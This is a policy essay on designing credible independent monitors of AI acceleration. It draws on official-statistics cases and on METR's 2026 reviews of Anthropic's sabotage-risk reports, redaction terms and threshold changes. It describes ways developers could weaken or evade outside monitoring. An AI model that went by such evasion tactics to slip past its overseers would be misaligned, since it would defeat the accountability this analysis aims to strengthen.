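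A monitor of AI acceleration therefore needs rules that outsiders can see it follow or break from its first announcement, because it doesn't have time to earn a reputation it could rely on instead.

### Fixed measures and release dates

Choosing the measure and the threshold in advance stops a monitor from picking whichever gives the answer it wants. Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a result can change without such a rule. The company reported that none of 16 staff thought the model could be made into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought the follow-up could have pressured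 them. Under a rule written beforehand to report first answers with any revisions beside them, Anthropic would have reported 5 of 16 along with the revised answers.

A monitor that wants to evade a commitment to a fixed measure usually commits to several and puts the most convenient one in the headline. A fixed measure can also stop tracking progress, as Anthropic's best task-based tests did when its models saturated them. The monitor should say in advance which measure will go in the headline and what will replace it once the best models pass, say, 90% of the test.

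A release calendar stops officials from choosing a convenient date. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announces the dates of its monthly jobs reports well in advance, so a late report is obvious. But a calendar doesn't guarantee that there will be data to publish. The bureau did not survey households during the government shutdown of October and November 2025, so there is no official US unemployment rate for October 2025. An AI company could similarly leave a monitor without data by delaying access until the publication date had passed. The monitor should still publish on that date and list what it requested but did not receive.

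### Who sees the result early

Early access gives people time to trade on a result, prepare a flattering account of it or press for changes. British ministers and officials could see many official statistics up to 24 hours before release until the Office for National Statistics ended the practice in July 2017. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe found in *Drift Begone!* that prices had tended to move in the right direction before British releases and that this drift faded after the change, which suggests that somebody had been trading on the figures.

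Even a hint about unpublished figures can move markets. On 1 June 2018, President Trump posted that he was looking forward to seeing the jobs numbers, which his advisers had received the day before. He gave no figures, but bond yields rose more than an hour before the bureau published a strong report.

AI evaluators' confidentiality rules are mainly meant to stop leaks of what companies tell them. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. These rules do not limit what a company can do with an early copy of the evaluator's findings.

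A company should be allowed to see a draft, because it needs to correct errors and mark its secrets, but the monitor can publish what changed. Anthropic saw METR's first review of the Opus 4.6 report about a week before the final version and revised its report in response. METR's second review dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published both versions and listed the differences, so readers can judge whether Anthropic had answered those objections.

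### Dismissals, prosecutions and budgets

On 1 August 2025 the BLS reported that US employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. Career staff compile the jobs report, and commissioners see the numbers only once they are final.

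McEntarfer's four-year term did not prevent her dismissal, because the law lets a president end it early. Nor did a 2024 federal rule telling departments not to interfere with their statistical agencies. The release procedures worked better, and the bureau kept publishing weak figures. On 5 September it reported a gain of just 22,000 jobs in August and revised June's figure to a loss. Four days later it estimated that the economy had added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March than it had previously reported.

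The measured effect on public trust is modest. In surveys for the American Statistical Association, the share of US adults who said they trusted federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 52% in September. The dismissal happened between the two surveys, but so did the president's accusation that the figures were false, the large revisions and weeks of argument about both. With samples of 1,000, a five-point fall would barely exceed sampling error.

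An average also hides which figures people should now doubt, which is more useful to know. After a commissioner loses her job over weak numbers, readers have reason to discount strong numbers but not weak ones. Similarly, if the head of an AI monitor were dismissed after an alert, readers would have reason to trust the monitor's next "normal" less, but its next alert at least as much as before.

Argentina's government went further. From 2007 it replaced staff who worked on the consumer price index, and official inflation then ran at roughly 8% a year while online prices suggested about 20%. It also fined private economists who published higher estimates. Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia later found in survey experiments that Argentines adjusted for the bias in the official figures rather than simply believing or ignoring them. They could do this because they bought groceries every week.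 Hardly anyone outside an AI company has a comparable way to check an acceleration factor.

Protected tenure does not shield an official from prosecution. Andreas Georgiou, who ran Greece's statistical agency from 2010, revised the 2009 budget deficit upward to 15.4% of GDP, and the European Union's statistical office accepted the figures. A Greek court still gave him a suspended two-year sentence in 2017 for submitting them without a vote of the agency's board. A law that creates an AI monitor should therefore specify who has final authority over an assessment and protect that person from legal action over honest assessments.

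AI companies can also control a monitor less visibly, through its funding. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building such capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR took no payment for its November assessment, but it does accept free access and model use from the companies it evaluates. A levy on all frontier developers, set for several years at a time, would prevent any one company from withdrawing money to punish a monitor for a finding, though the companies could still lobby jointly to cut the levy.

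### Redactions and changes of method

A public record of redactions stops a company from quietly deleting an awkward passage, but the company can avoid this by leaving the passage out from the start. In March, METR examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 and thought all five reasonable on the whole. But Anthropic had told METR things that were never in the report, and METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate. A better record would list every kind of evidence the monitor used and mark what readers can see, as METR did with its table in November.

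California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, makes part of this compulsory for large developers. They may redact the safety documents they have to publish, but they must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the grounds for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law covers the developers' own documents, not an outside monitor's assessment.

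A duty to explain changes of method makes it harder to improve a figure by redefining it, but individual explanations do not reveal a pattern. Critics reckon that Britain changed how it counted unemployed benefit claimants about thirty times in the 1980s and early 1990s, and that nearly every change lowered the count. Ministers could give a reason for each one. A monitor should therefore also publish the old and new figures side by side for at least a year. For example, it could show the acceleration factor on both an old capability index and its replacement, so readers can see how much of any change comes from the switch.

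### METR's terms in 2026

METR's right to publish grew during 2026, though not in a straight line.

| Publication | What companies could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 report, March | Veto publication or redact | Say throughout that a review was under way, and indicate redactions |
| Report on four companies, May | Redact, or leave silently before approving any disclosure | Publish without the companies' approval |
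| Review of misalignment, October | Veto publication or redact | Disclose these terms |
| Two publications on automated research, November | Redact non-public information | Disclose redactions and whether findings depended on them |

In March, METR could mention the review while it was under way, so readers could have noticed a veto. The May terms removed the veto but added an exit that nobody outside would notice. METR acknowledged that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It explained that its work relies on good relationships with them.

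METR made those choices itself, and its contracts did not require them, so a stronger right to publish would not have prevented them. METR's candour helps readers, but they can't tell how many claims it dropped.

The November terms follow an approach to transparency that METR published in October. They worked in one important respect, because METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, which contradicted the company's public statement. But Anthropic had committed only to not blocking the verdict, and had made no commitment to let anyone check it, so the terms could not prevent it from redacting most of the evidence behind the companion assessment.

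### Anthropic's evaluators, the accord and the bills

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. It also said that evaluators should have expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team's six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

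SE Gyges (2026) had already argued, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that it is not, because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it and some of METR's staff have social ties to AI companies that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR disclosed those ties itself. The November publications show that the arrangement can produce an unwelcome verdict, but they do not resolve the problem of authority, because a company may tolerate criticism this year and end the monitor's access next year. A contract with a fixed term and a public notice period would at least make a company's withdrawal public and slow.

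Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise without letting its evaluator publish anything. Anthropic noted in September that there were no standards for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report.

Legislation could settle both questions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released, and the draft SAFE AI Act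 would put government evaluators inside companies.

None of these powers would by itself make the regulator publish an assessment of acceleration. The regulator could evaluate a model and block it without telling rival developers why. To bind the regulator, a bill would have to require it to publish by a set date, specify the measures and name an official to sign the assessment. The bill would also have to say whether the president can remove that official, because a four-year term gave little protection at the BLS.

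### Who may move a threshold

Thresholds are easiest to set before any developer is near them, and developers are most tempted to change them as they get close. In May 2025, about a week before it activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended its policy so that the matching security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but the timing made them hard to believe. It also changed its threshold for automated research in 2026, when its models were approaching it.

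Under California's law, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company therefore has to explain a change it has already decided on. The US Constitution is stricter about congressional pay. A change takes effect only after the next House election, so members cannot be sure of benefiting from it.

A similar rule for AI could freeze a threshold whenever it falls inside the monitor's published range. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's index ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic could not have raised its threshold of 2 on its own. With the same interval, OpenAI could still have changed its threshold of 5. A company could always tighten a frozen threshold, but to loosen one it would need the agreement of a regulator with no stake in the result. The monitor would then report against both the old and new thresholds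 for a year.

The freeze has to bind the monitor as well, because its staff may want to move an alert level to avoid an unpopular decision. Some thresholds will turn out to be badly chosen, and a freeze would keep them in force longer. It would also give companies a reason to write high or vague thresholds, so it would work best if a law set the thresholds instead of each company.
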